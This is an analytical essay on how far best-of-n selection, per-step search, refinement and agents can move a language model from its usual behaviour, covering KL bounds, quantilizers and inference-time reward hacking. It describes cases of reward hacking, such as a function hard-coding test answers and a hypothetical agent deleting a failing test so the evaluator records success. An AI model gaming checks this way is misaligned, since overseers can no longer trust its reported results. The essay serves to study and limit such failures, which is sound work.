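# One-round selection, repeated search and how far each moves a model from its usual behaviour

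## Policies, evaluators and the two meanings of support

A language model can give better answers without retraining. The simplest method is to have the model write many complete answers to the same question and return the one a scoring program rates highest. Other methods intervene while the model is working, by choosing among possible next steps, feeding criticism back to it, or letting it act in a computer system and react to the results. Researchers disagree about how far each method can move a model from its usual behaviour, and in particular about whether selection turns the model into a maximiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest.

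Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this does not make the finished model seek reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so training leaves the model with a set of dispositions rather than a desire for high scores. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes a related distinction between systems that assess candidate actions and take the best, and systems that have learned a mapping from inputs to solutions.

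When a scorer picks among a trained model's outputs, part of the combined system does look for the highest score. Turner's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* warns that searching all possible plans for the one with the best grade will turn up plans that fool the grader. A commenter asked whether an agent that considers only a few plans isn't still maximising over those few. Turner thought calling this maximising was misleading, because he considers perhaps three plans at a time and most of the work goes into generating them. He granted that even a small search might find a plan that fools the grader, but asked how large that risk is numerically. Another commenter worried that if planning works, people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans, and someone will have to find a safe way to do it.

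Turner's request for numbers is a good place to start. Picking once among three plans is very little search, but picking among three options at each of fifty steps might not be.

### Four procedures on one task

Suppose a model is asked to write a short Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. It writes the function one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling rule draws one. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses "policy" for the way a model samples each next token. This is the usual sense, in which a policy is the probability distribution over outputs or actions that a model gives for an input. The base policy is the one that a selection procedure starts from.

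An evaluator is whatever scores the outputs. Here it could be a suite of five tests, each with a list and its correct median. The share of tests passed is the proxy score, which stands in for what the user wants, a function that works on every list. A function that stores the five expected answers and looks them up passes every test but is useless on other lists. Raising the proxy score without raising true quality, or while lowering it, is reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in a production system. A revised prompt used vocabulary that scored well with a model judge, and the judge's pass rate for written rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at the actual job, finding defects, did not change.

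Best-of-n is the simplest way to use an evaluator. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as widely used. The model independently writes, say, 16 complete functions. The tests score all 16, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The evaluator affects which candidate the user sees but not what any candidate contains.

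Per-step selection makes choices while the function is being written. The model proposes four versions of the first line, an evaluator keeps one, the model proposes four continuations of that line, and so on to the end. A test suite can't check half a function, so the usual evaluator is a process reward model, a second model trained to score partial solutions. In the plain version, the search never returns to a discarded line. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) also ran, on numerical optimisation problems, a tree-search variant that keeps every candidate and can return to a branch it had left.

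In iterative refinement the model writes a whole function, receives comments on it, and writes a new version, several times over. The comments might be test results, or the opinion of another model. What carries forward is the text in the context, the input that the model reads before it writes. The weights stay frozen throughout. Redko and colleagues set this out in two lines. If θ stands for the weights, cₖ for the context after k rounds, xₖ₊₁ for the next candidate and yₖ₊₁ for the feedback on it, then

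xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ) and cₖ₊₁ = π(cₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁),

where q is the step that produces a candidate and π (in their notation, not a policy) is the surrounding program that updates the context. θ carries no index because it never changes. Feedback alters what the model reads but not how it reads it. In one of their set-ups, for writing low-level programs for graphics chips, a coding model works with two helpers for up to five rounds: one suggests improvements when the program is correct, and the other prescribes a fix when it isn't.

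Refinement can involve no selection, with each version replacing the last, or it can involve a lot. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) study a method that adds only high-reward outputs to the context, so the model builds on earlier successes and never sees the failures.

An agent is a model that acts in an environment. Given the median task, it might open the project's files, write a function, run the tests, read the error message and edit a line. The model proposes each action and typically also selects it, in the sense that the system carries out the one action the policy samples, without ranking alternatives. The environment then returns a response. The record of actions and responses carries forward in the context, and the state of the machine, including any edited files, also persists. If the agent has permission to change the test file, it can delete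 a failing test, and an evaluator that uses only the final test report would score the result as a success.

For the agent and the stepwise procedures, the natural unit of analysis is the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of steps, including any responses from the environment.

### What a policy can produce, and what it will produce

Selection only picks from outputs the model produces, so it can never return anything outside the model's support, the set of outputs to which the policy assigns more than zero probability. This common argument is correct, but it rules out almost nothing because the support includes almost every possible output.

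The last stage of a language model is the softmax function, which turns a raw score zᵢ for each token into a probability by dividing exp(zᵢ) by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token gets some probability, and so does every finite sequence that the generation rules permit. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, and Wahi both make this point and conclude that literal support is the wrong thing to argue about. The support includes the function with the stored answers, the text of any novel, and a working exploit for any piece of software, whether or not anyone has discovered it.

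The one real exception is that many systems do not sample from the full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each point, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9. Both methods set the probability of every other token to exactly zero. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much this removes by checking which words human writers had chosen in fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. Averaged over five open models, top-k sampling made about 18% of the human-chosen tokens unreachable with k = 10 and about 8% with k = 50. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 also removed about 8%. These are rates per token, and Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that they do not translate directly into the share of whole passages that a model can no longer write. Changing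 the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution, removes nothing by itself, although the default settings of sampling software may also cut tokens.

At the extreme, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the policy gives exactly one response to each prompt. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses such a policy as its baseline. Best-of-16 with this policy would compare 16 identical responses. "Policy" here therefore has to mean the model together with its sampling rule, because changing the rule can change which responses are reachable even if the model stays the same.

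Leaving truncation aside, the useful notion is practical reach, the set of outputs likely enough to appear within a feasible number of samples. If a policy solves a problem with probability s on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 1/1000, that is about 10% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. For s = 10⁻¹², the chance is negligible even with 5,000 attempts, although the solution is still in the literal support.

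Wu and colleagues illustrate how much the budget matters on real problems. Their base model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 12% of a set of hard graph-colouring questions with one attempt each and all of them with 2,048 attempts each. On puzzles that ask for the number of legs in a group of animals, the same model went from 4% to 40% with 1,024 attempts. More than half of the puzzles were still beyond its practical reach at that budget, even though their correct answers are in its literal support, just as the graph-colouring answers are.

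The literature uses one word for both ideas. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) counts a problem as on the base model's support only when the model gives a correct response a non-trivial probability, and as off the support when the model does little better than a uniform guess. *MInTRL* (2026), on reinforcement learning from corrected attempts, defines an "ε-support" by a probability threshold ε. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses how the results of selection depend on the policy's "coverage", a closely related concept. When a paper reports that a method cannot leave the base model's support, it usually means practical reach, so the claim depends on a budget or a threshold.

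### How a chain of choices can travel

Per-step selection also stays within the literal support. The policy could have written each kept line after the lines before it, so the probability that it writes the whole function unaided is a product of positive conditional probabilities, and is therefore positive. The same holds for an agent's trajectory, provided that each response from the environment was possible too. The model could therefore have produced by itself nearly everything that any of the four procedures produces. The important question is how improbable the result was beforehand, and a chained procedure can reach improbable results in three ways.

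The effect of selection can multiply over repeated rounds. If an evaluator three times in a row keeps a line that the policy writes one time in four, the unaided policy would have written the whole sequence one time in 64, and longer chains produce much less likely sequences. *MInTRL* has a result of this form, in which N successive corrections can reveal correct attempts that are less likely under the current policy by a fixed factor raised to the power N.

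The chain can also lead to inputs that are rare in the policy's ordinary use. For example, selection might keep an unusual second line, or the context might fill up with five failed drafts and complaints about each. The model still assigns a probability to every next token, but its good record on normal prompts is weak evidence about what it will do on these inputs. The result might be a clever shortcut or just a worse function. This can happen without any further selection, because the policy's most likely continuation of a strange beginning may also be strange.

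Finally, the evaluator or the environment can supply information. Suppose a test reports "expected 2.5, got 2". The model now has evidence that its function mishandles lists of even length, and a correct version that was unlikely before may become its most likely output. Best-of-n gets much less information from the evaluator. Picking one candidate out of 16 conveys at most four bits (log₂ 16), while an error message or the contents of a file can convey thousands.

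### Measuring the distance

The standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words: draw outputs from the new policy, ask each time how many times more likely the new policy made that output than the base policy did, and average the logarithm of the answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

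A base policy writes a function that passes all the tests 10% of the time and one that fails the other 90%. Best-of-16 raises the pass rate to 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The divergence is then 0.81 × ln(0.81/0.10) + 0.19 × ln(0.19/0.90), or about 1.4 nats. A policy that always passes would have a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If the base policy passed only one time in a million, that figure would be 13.8 nats. Making an event of probability p certain takes at least ln(1/p) nats, so the divergence tracks improbability fairly directly. For best-of-n, it cannot exceed ln n on any task. Wahi notes that the divergence is infinite if the new policy produces something to which the base policy gives zero probability, as can happen after truncation.

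The KL divergence over a trajectory is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, with the expectation taken over trajectories of the new policy. If both policies act in the same environment, its responses add nothing to the sum, because they are equally likely under both policies given the same history. An agent that samples every action from the base policy, without selection, therefore has zero divergence from that policy in the same environment, however odd the files it has read or the state in which it leaves the machine. Of the three ways a model can move from its usual behaviour, this comparison measures only selection. The effect of feedback does appear when the baseline is the same model answering the original prompt without feedback, so a figure in nats means little unless the baseline is known.

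A large divergence also does not imply a bad outcome. Wahi constructs a case with three equally likely outputs, one of which the evaluator overrates. One policy moves 0.28 nats from the base and cuts the probability of the overrated output from 33% to 15%. Another moves only 0.013 nats but raises that probability to 40%.

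## The case that one round of selection stays near the policy

Turner asked for numbers on the risk of choosing among a few plans. For a single choice among complete outputs, best-of-n makes any given output at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy. Picking the best of three plans can therefore at most triple the chance of getting any particular bad one. This limit holds for every evaluator, even one that an attacker designed.

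Best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the n samples. If the base policy produces that output with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. The same bound holds for a class of outputs, such as all functions that delete the user's files, with p as the total probability of the class. If that probability is one in a billion, best-of-1,000 returns a member of the class at most one time in a million.

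The optimistic case rests mainly on the contrast with a real maximiser, which has no such limit. A system that searched every possible output for the highest score would return the top scorer with certainty, even if the base policy would write that output only one time in 10³⁰. Best-of-1,000 would return it at most one time in 10²⁷.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities. Let F(y) be the chance that a base sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs share a score, best-of-n returns y with probability

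F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

because all n samples must score no higher than y, and they must not all score lower. For an individually rare output whose score sits at percentile u of the base distribution (with u between 0 and 1), this works out to a multiplier of about n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the very best-scoring outputs become 16 times as likely, an output at the 83rd percentile keeps roughly its old probability, and an output at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Best-of-n is much more drastic in removing low scorers than in promoting high ones.

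### What n samples buy in nats

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the outputs that best-of-n returns, which is why it can't exceed ln n. The sharper bound is

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The bound is lower than ln n because most winners score a little below the top of the scale, where the multiplier is smaller than n. If u is the winner's percentile, the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n for the highest of n random percentiles, so the bound is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This comes to 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

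Many earlier papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, and that the gap can grow without limit when the policy has few distinct outputs. In their simplest case, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, as n grows. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Once the samples include the best available output, drawing more doesn't change which output is selected. With L equally likely outputs, the divergence levels off at around n = L.

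The same thing happens with real models on prompts that leave little room for variety. For the question "What is the capital of France?", put to a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the formula already gave a value much too high at about 20 samples. The median function from the previous section has a similar ceiling, at 2.3 nats, under a pass/fail test.

Moving far from the policy also takes many samples. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning in the settings it had studied, such as summarisation, typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach that distance, and ten times as many for every further 2.3 nats. OpenAI therefore describes the method as suitable only for a small amount of optimisation. It also cautions that nats from different methods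 are not equivalent. At small distances, best-of-n produces more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning does.

One round of selection can also raise the evaluator's scores without moving the model far. Beirami and colleagues show that, by those scores, the best of n samples beats a fresh base sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and comes close to that limit when repeated outputs are rare. With 16 samples the limit is about 94%, and the model moves less than two nats from the base policy. OpenAI found that even best-of-4 selection made people prefer the answers of WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answering model, noticeably more often.

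### The quantilizer guarantee

Jessica Taylor's paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* proposes a design meant to impose a limit of this kind. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

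The guarantee concerns harm that the score fails to register. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, never less than zero, let P be the trusted distribution and let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. Q squeezes all its probability into a fraction q of P's, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] / q.

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The score does not appear in the inequality, so the bound holds for any goal, however badly specified. If the trusted distribution does an average of £10 of unnoticed damage per task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does an average of at most £1,000.

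Taylor also proved that no other method does better with the same information. If the designers know only that the trusted distribution is acceptable and that harm is never negative, they have to limit how much any action's probability can rise. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under a limit of 1/q by applying the full increase to the highest-scoring actions.

The guarantee can fail if harm is allowed to be negative, because good actions then offset bad ones in the average. Suppose half of the trusted actions do £100 of good and the other half do £100 of damage. The average harm is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 whose score favours the damaging half does £100 of damage every time. If only the damage is counted, the trusted average is £50 and the guarantee correctly gives a limit of £100. The guarantee also covers only one choice. If each action in a long sequence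 is quantilized separately, the 1/q factors can multiply together.

The quantilizer guarantee requires only that the average harm under the trusted distribution is finite, so it can hold even if harm has no upper limit. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay about building quantilizers out of language models, objected that the guarantee disappears in that case. The objection still matters in practice, because a rare catastrophe can make up most of the average harm without appearing in any sample that anyone has looked at.

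Best-of-n satisfies the same inequality with 1/q replaced by n, since its multiplier is at most n. In this sense best-of-100 approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer returns only outputs in the top 1% and does not favour the higher-ranked ones among them. Best-of-100 does favour the upper end of the top 1%, but about 37% of the time none of its samples falls in that range and it returns something lower. It therefore moves slightly less far from the policy than the quantilizer does, 3.6 nats compared with 4.6.

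Beirami and colleagues analyse a simple procedure that keeps sampling until an output reaches a fixed score. If that score marks the boundary of the top fraction q, the procedure is exactly a quantilizer, and it needs 1/q samples on average.

The bigger difference appears when someone adds computing power. In best-of-n, n sets both how many candidates the evaluator scores and how hard the procedure selects, so going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the multiplier from 100 to 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws 10,000 samples picks at random from the best 100, so its multiplier stays at 100.

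### A multiplier protects only against rare flaws

All these guarantees are relative to the base policy. Suppose that policy writes a flawed output with probability 0.001, and the evaluator prefers the flawed output to everything else. Best-of-1,000 returns it whenever it appears among the samples, which is 63% of the time. The bound still holds, but it is useless here because np is 1 and no probability can exceed 1. The table gives the chance of returning the flaw, in this worst case, for several base rates.

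| Base rate of the flaw | Best-of-16 | Best-of-1,000 | Best-of-60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000016% | 0.0001% | 0.006% |

The optimistic case is very strong in the bottom row and has no force in the top right-hand corner. Which row applies is an empirical question that is hard to settle by testing. A flaw with probability 0.001 has a 5% chance of being absent from 3,000 samples. A developer who reads 3,000 outputs and finds nothing wrong therefore has fairly weak grounds for running best-of-1,000 with a scorer that might rate the flaw highly.

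*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a more basic doubt about the trusted distribution. It proposes prompting a language model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish some task, then sampling many times and keeping the best output. The model might instead write as someone who only believes they are good, or as a deceptive AI imitating a good person. Lowering q to get more capable answers means selecting from less likely outputs, where such characters could appear. The essay concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes it more powerful also weakens the guarantee. A commenter accepts this trade-off but argues that filtering adds only a minor statistical risk, and that the larger risk is that the training distribution was never safe. The commenter says quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search without a trusted distribution,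 not to improve on the distribution itself.

The worst case so far assumes an evaluator that ranks a flawed output first. Selection makes this more likely than one might expect, because the highest score among many candidates tends to go to an output that is good, overrated by the evaluator, or a bit of both. Economists call the equivalent effect in auctions the winner's curse, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

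### When more samples make the answer worse

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, published in 2021 by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, is an early and clear example of this. They trained a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters, to judge solutions to school-level arithmetic problems, and used it to pick one solution from many. Performance improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They attributed the decline to larger searches eventually finding wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. In most of their tests they used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

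They also found that letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer partly fixed the problem. With 100 solutions, letting the top three to five vote worked best. With 3,200, the best number was roughly 30, or about 1%, so the better procedure at large n resembled a quantilizer followed by a vote.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out when the decline begins. They define a hacking threshold, the setting beyond which true quality falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n, with r(u) as the average true quality of outputs at proxy percentile u, the threshold is the n at which

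∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only for u above e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1% of proxy scores when n = 100. Increasing n shifts probability into this top range from all lower scores, mostly from those just below it. More samples therefore help as long as the outputs in the top 1/n are truly better than the ones they replace, and hacking begins when they are worse. An evaluator can be right about 99% of outputs and still cause a decline at n = 1,000, because nearly all the winners then come from the other 1%.

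Khalaf and colleagues describe reward hacking as inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their theorem shows less than that. It allows true quality to rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n grows. Their stated assumptions seem to allow other patterns too. Suppose outputs are good between the 40th and 70th proxy percentiles and again above the 99th, and bad everywhere else. Best-of-n then returns a good output 31% of the time with one sample, 35% with two, 12% with ten and 63% with a hundred, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The list of four is complete if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That may be common, but a developer who sees quality fall cannot assume that it will keep falling, or that the first peak is the highest.

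Experiments by Khalaf and colleagues show that a proxy can undermine best-of-n even if it is unreliable for only a small share of responses. In one, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true score only at the top end. They compared plain best-of-n with a softer rule that picks among the candidates at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with their scores. Even when the reversal affected just the top 5%, the softer rule beat plain best-of-n by about 10% in true reward from around 50 samples onwards. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on preference labels generated by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels corrupted. With some of these proxies, true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger. Others disagreed with the larger model from the start, and it was then best not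 to select at all. Their tuning method finds the right setting in advance, but it needs a set of outputs with true scores, or at least scores from a much better judge.

### How coverage sets the price

One might respond by always keeping n small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* explains why this can be costly. The paper compares best-of-n with some better policy and asks how far its true reward falls short. Two quantities determine the answer. One is the evaluator's error ε, the root-mean-square gap between proxy and true reward on ordinary base outputs. The other is the coverage coefficient C, the average, over the better policy's outputs, of how many times more likely they are under that policy than under the base. If the better policy always writes a correct solution, and the base policy does so one time in 200, then C is 200. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant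 factors, the shortfall is at most

C ln(1/ε)/n + √(n ε²),

once n is somewhat larger than C. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good output is more likely to be among the samples. The second grows, and it comes directly from the multiplier. If no output becomes more than n times as likely, the evaluator's average squared error on the selected outputs is at most n times its error on ordinary ones. The inequality behind the optimistic case is thus also the source of the warning. An evaluator with a typical error of 0.05 on base outputs could have a typical error of 0.2 on the winners of best-of-16, and at n = 400 the bound allows an error as large as the whole scale.

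This is an upper limit, but the paper also constructs cases in which best-of-n does lose about √(n ε²). The dilemma is worst for weak base policies. A policy that rarely writes good answers needs a large n to find one, but the evaluator is least reliable when n is large. Any method of selecting from the same samples has a shortfall of at least ¼√(C ε²) on some problems. If the evaluator is exact, as a sound proof checker is, ε is zero and more samples never hurt.

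*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a procedure that controls the strength of selection separately from the number of samples. It rejects outputs that score below a threshold and accepts those above it with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. A second parameter limits how much any output's probability can rise, however many samples the procedure draws. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell for several base models as the number of samples grew, while the new procedure's accuracy stayed level. Other sampling methods also fix the target distribution in advance and use extra computation only to approximate it more closely.

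### Disputes and remedies in 2026

Sriraman and Block dispute part of the analysis in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which concluded that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result even with a perfectly chosen n. They attribute this conclusion to how the paper measured success. It used squared error, which depends on the scale of the rewards, even though multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which output wins. Developers also tend to train and test reward models on comparisons between pairs of responses. Sriraman and Block therefore measure how often the evaluator and the true ranking disagree about a random pair, and judge the outcome by how often the selected response beats a base response. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They add that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or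 beat the more complicated procedure.

However, a win rate records only whether a response is worse than a typical one, not by how much, so a slightly clumsy answer and a catastrophic one both count as a single loss. This is probably fine for choosing between chatbot replies, but expected reward, or the expected harm in the quantilizer guarantee, is more relevant to someone worried about rare and severe harm.

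The two papers agree that a large n is dangerous. Sriraman and Block's bound also contains a term that grows with n, in proportion to the rate of disagreement. Their fix is to draw N samples and return a random one from the top N/M, where M stays the same as N increases. This is the quantilizer rule with q = 1/M, though they derive it differently, by solving an optimisation problem that penalises distance from the base policy. Its performance guarantee does not get worse with more samples. Someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect developers to keep using plain best-of-n wherever they can tune n.

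Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, correct the scores instead of limiting the selection. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the base policy. The network tends to predict poorly on unfamiliar responses, and their method, called caution, subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to the prediction error. A long, orderly but wrong answer that ranked first out of 1,000 with the reward model alone fell to 996th after the penalty, while a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first.

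The tests of caution used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 samples per problem. They covered GSM8K, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
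|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline everywhere but did not eliminate it. More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that on the two harder sets, the best rule ignored the reward model and chose the answer that looked most typical. That makes sense if the reward model's scores on those problems were mostly noise or worse. But a method that prefers familiar answers will tend to pass over unusual correct solutions, which are often what a large search is meant to find. These results come from one small model and mainly one reward model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

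The BIG-Bench Hard result shows that staying near the policy does not ensure good answers, though the optimistic case tends to treat the two as one claim. With 512 samples, selection by the reward model made no answer more than 512 times as likely as before and moved the policy by at most 5.2 nats. It stayed near the policy in the sense that the theorems guarantee, but more than 98% of its answers were wrong. Selection can also move the policy further and give a good result. A proof checker that picks out a correct proof the model writes one time in a million moves the policy 13.8 nats, and the user gets a correct proof. To infer safety from nearness, one needs to know that the base policy produces serious flaws much less often than one time in n, or that the evaluator does not favour them when they appear. Neither fact follows from n or from the KL divergence.

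## The case that repeated selection goes far beyond it

The limits on best-of-n and quantilizers apply only to a single choice. In a forum discussion of quantilizers, one participant accepted that taking a 99th-percentile action is reasonable if most of the danger lies in rare plans that score even higher but are actually bad. They objected, though, that a chain of 100 such actions is nothing like a single 99th-percentile policy.

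If a salesperson writes 100 versions of a 100-sentence sales letter and sends the pushiest, the customer gets a letter that the salesperson writes about one time in 100. If every sentence instead comes from the pushiest 1% of what the salesperson might write at that point, the customer gets a letter that the salesperson would write one time in 10²⁰⁰ without this selection.

The quantilizer guarantee weakens at the same rate. Over T quantilized steps, the factor of 1/q becomes (1/q)ᵀ, and the limit on expected harm becomes

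E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] / qᵀ.

In the earlier example, with average damage of £10 and q = 0.01, the limit rises from £1,000 for a single choice to £100 billion for five quantilized steps. The actual damage may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out damage that large.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. It also gives a reason to expect that a quantilizer won't delegate its task to a maximiser: if such delegation is very rare under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. Repeated selection weakens this argument, because delegation can consist of ordinary steps that programmers often take, such as downloading an optimisation library, writing a scoring function and leaving a loop running overnight.

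One remedy is to quantilize the policy for the whole task instead of each action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It represents unknown harm as a penalty in the reward function and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. The penalty can include harm from a combination of steps only if the state records that combination. For a language model, the state might have to be the whole context, and there are far too many possible contexts for the algorithm to handle.

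### Four hundred samples, spent in two ways

Suppose a model writes a program in 100 steps, and an evaluator keeps the best of four candidates at each step, using 400 samples in total. A single round of best-of-4 moves the policy by at most ln 4 − 3/4, or 0.636 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the limit for repeated selection is the single-round limit multiplied by the expected number of steps, which is 63.6 nats here. Their proof separates the divergence at the first step from that over the rest of the output, then repeats this for the rest until the output ends.

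With 400 samples of the complete program and one selection at the end, the limit is 5.0 nats. A single round would need about 10²⁸ samples to raise the limit to 63.6 nats. Comparing the procedures by number of samples favours the single round, because a complete program is 100 times as long as a step, so the table compares them by how much text the model has to write.

| Procedure | Text written, in complete programs | Largest possible increase in an output's probability | Limit on divergence |
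|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, once | 4 | 4 times | 0.6 nats |
| Best-of-400, once | 400 | 400 times | 5.0 nats |
| Best-of-4 at each of 100 steps | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ times | 63.6 nats |

As with a single round, the true divergence can be well below the limit, for example when many steps are nearly forced, like closing a bracket. A large divergence also doesn't imply better output, because an evaluator that ranked candidate lines alphabetically could move the policy as far as an expert programmer could.

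*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives figures for a working system that builds each answer in blocks of 16 tokens, selecting each block from several candidates. The limit on how far this can move the model from its usual behaviour is about 2.9 nats with two candidates per block, 9.4 with four, 18.1 with eight and 27.7 with 16. These figures imply answers of about 15 blocks. A single round of selection would need about three trillion complete answers to have a limit of 27.7 nats. The system is designed to raise the lowest of several reward scores, which rose from 0.68 with two candidates to 1.27 with 16.

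Repeated selection can also produce much better results from the same number of samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simple case in which each symbol in a sequence is drawn independently and contributes separately to the reward. Good and bad symbols tend to balance out in long sequences, so nearly all of these sequences score close to the average. The number of samples one-round selection needs to beat the average by a fixed margin grows exponentially with sequence length. Selecting each symbol separately removes this dependence on length.

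Suppose a program has 100 lines and the model writes each one well half the time. With best-of-4 selection on each line, at least one candidate is good 15 times out of 16, so the finished program has about 94 good lines. The best of 400 complete programs has about 65 good lines. Sampling complete programs until one has at least 94 good lines would take around 10²¹ attempts. The example assumes that the evaluator recognises a good line and that no line affects the others, which is the most favourable case for per-step selection.

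### Coverage per action and per sequence

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a more general version of this gap. They start with a base policy π₀ and a target policy π*, such as the base policy restricted to outputs that pass a test. They then define two coverage coefficients, this time using the largest ratio between the policies and not an average:

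C_seq = max π*(y) / π₀(y), over complete outputs y,

C_act = max π*(yₕ | y₁…yₕ₋₁) / π₀(yₕ | y₁…yₕ₋₁), over all steps and histories.

The per-action coefficient, C_act, is never larger than the whole-sequence coefficient, C_seq, and it can be exponentially smaller. With H actions, C_act can be 2 while C_seq is 2ᴴ.

A combination lock with 100 switches shows how this happens. The base policy sets each switch up or down at random, and only one combination opens the lock. Each correct setting has probability 1/2, so C_act is 2, but the whole combination has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰. Trying complete combinations at random takes about 10³⁰ attempts on average. If the lock clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, each switch takes about two attempts, for a total of about 200.

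In Rohatgi and colleagues' analysis, a value function plays the part of the click. For a pass/fail task, the value V of a partial output is the probability that the base policy would go on to finish successfully. Sampling each action with probability proportional to

π₀(yₕ | y₁…yₕ₋₁) · V(y₁…yₕ)

reproduces the target policy exactly, in a time that grows with C_act × H. Rejecting complete outputs until one is acceptable takes a time that grows with C_seq.

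The value function is hard to obtain. For the lock, it drops to zero at the first wrong switch, so anyone who can compute it already knows the combination. Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing it exactly is usually intractable. Developers typically train an approximation instead, and its errors can accumulate along the chain.

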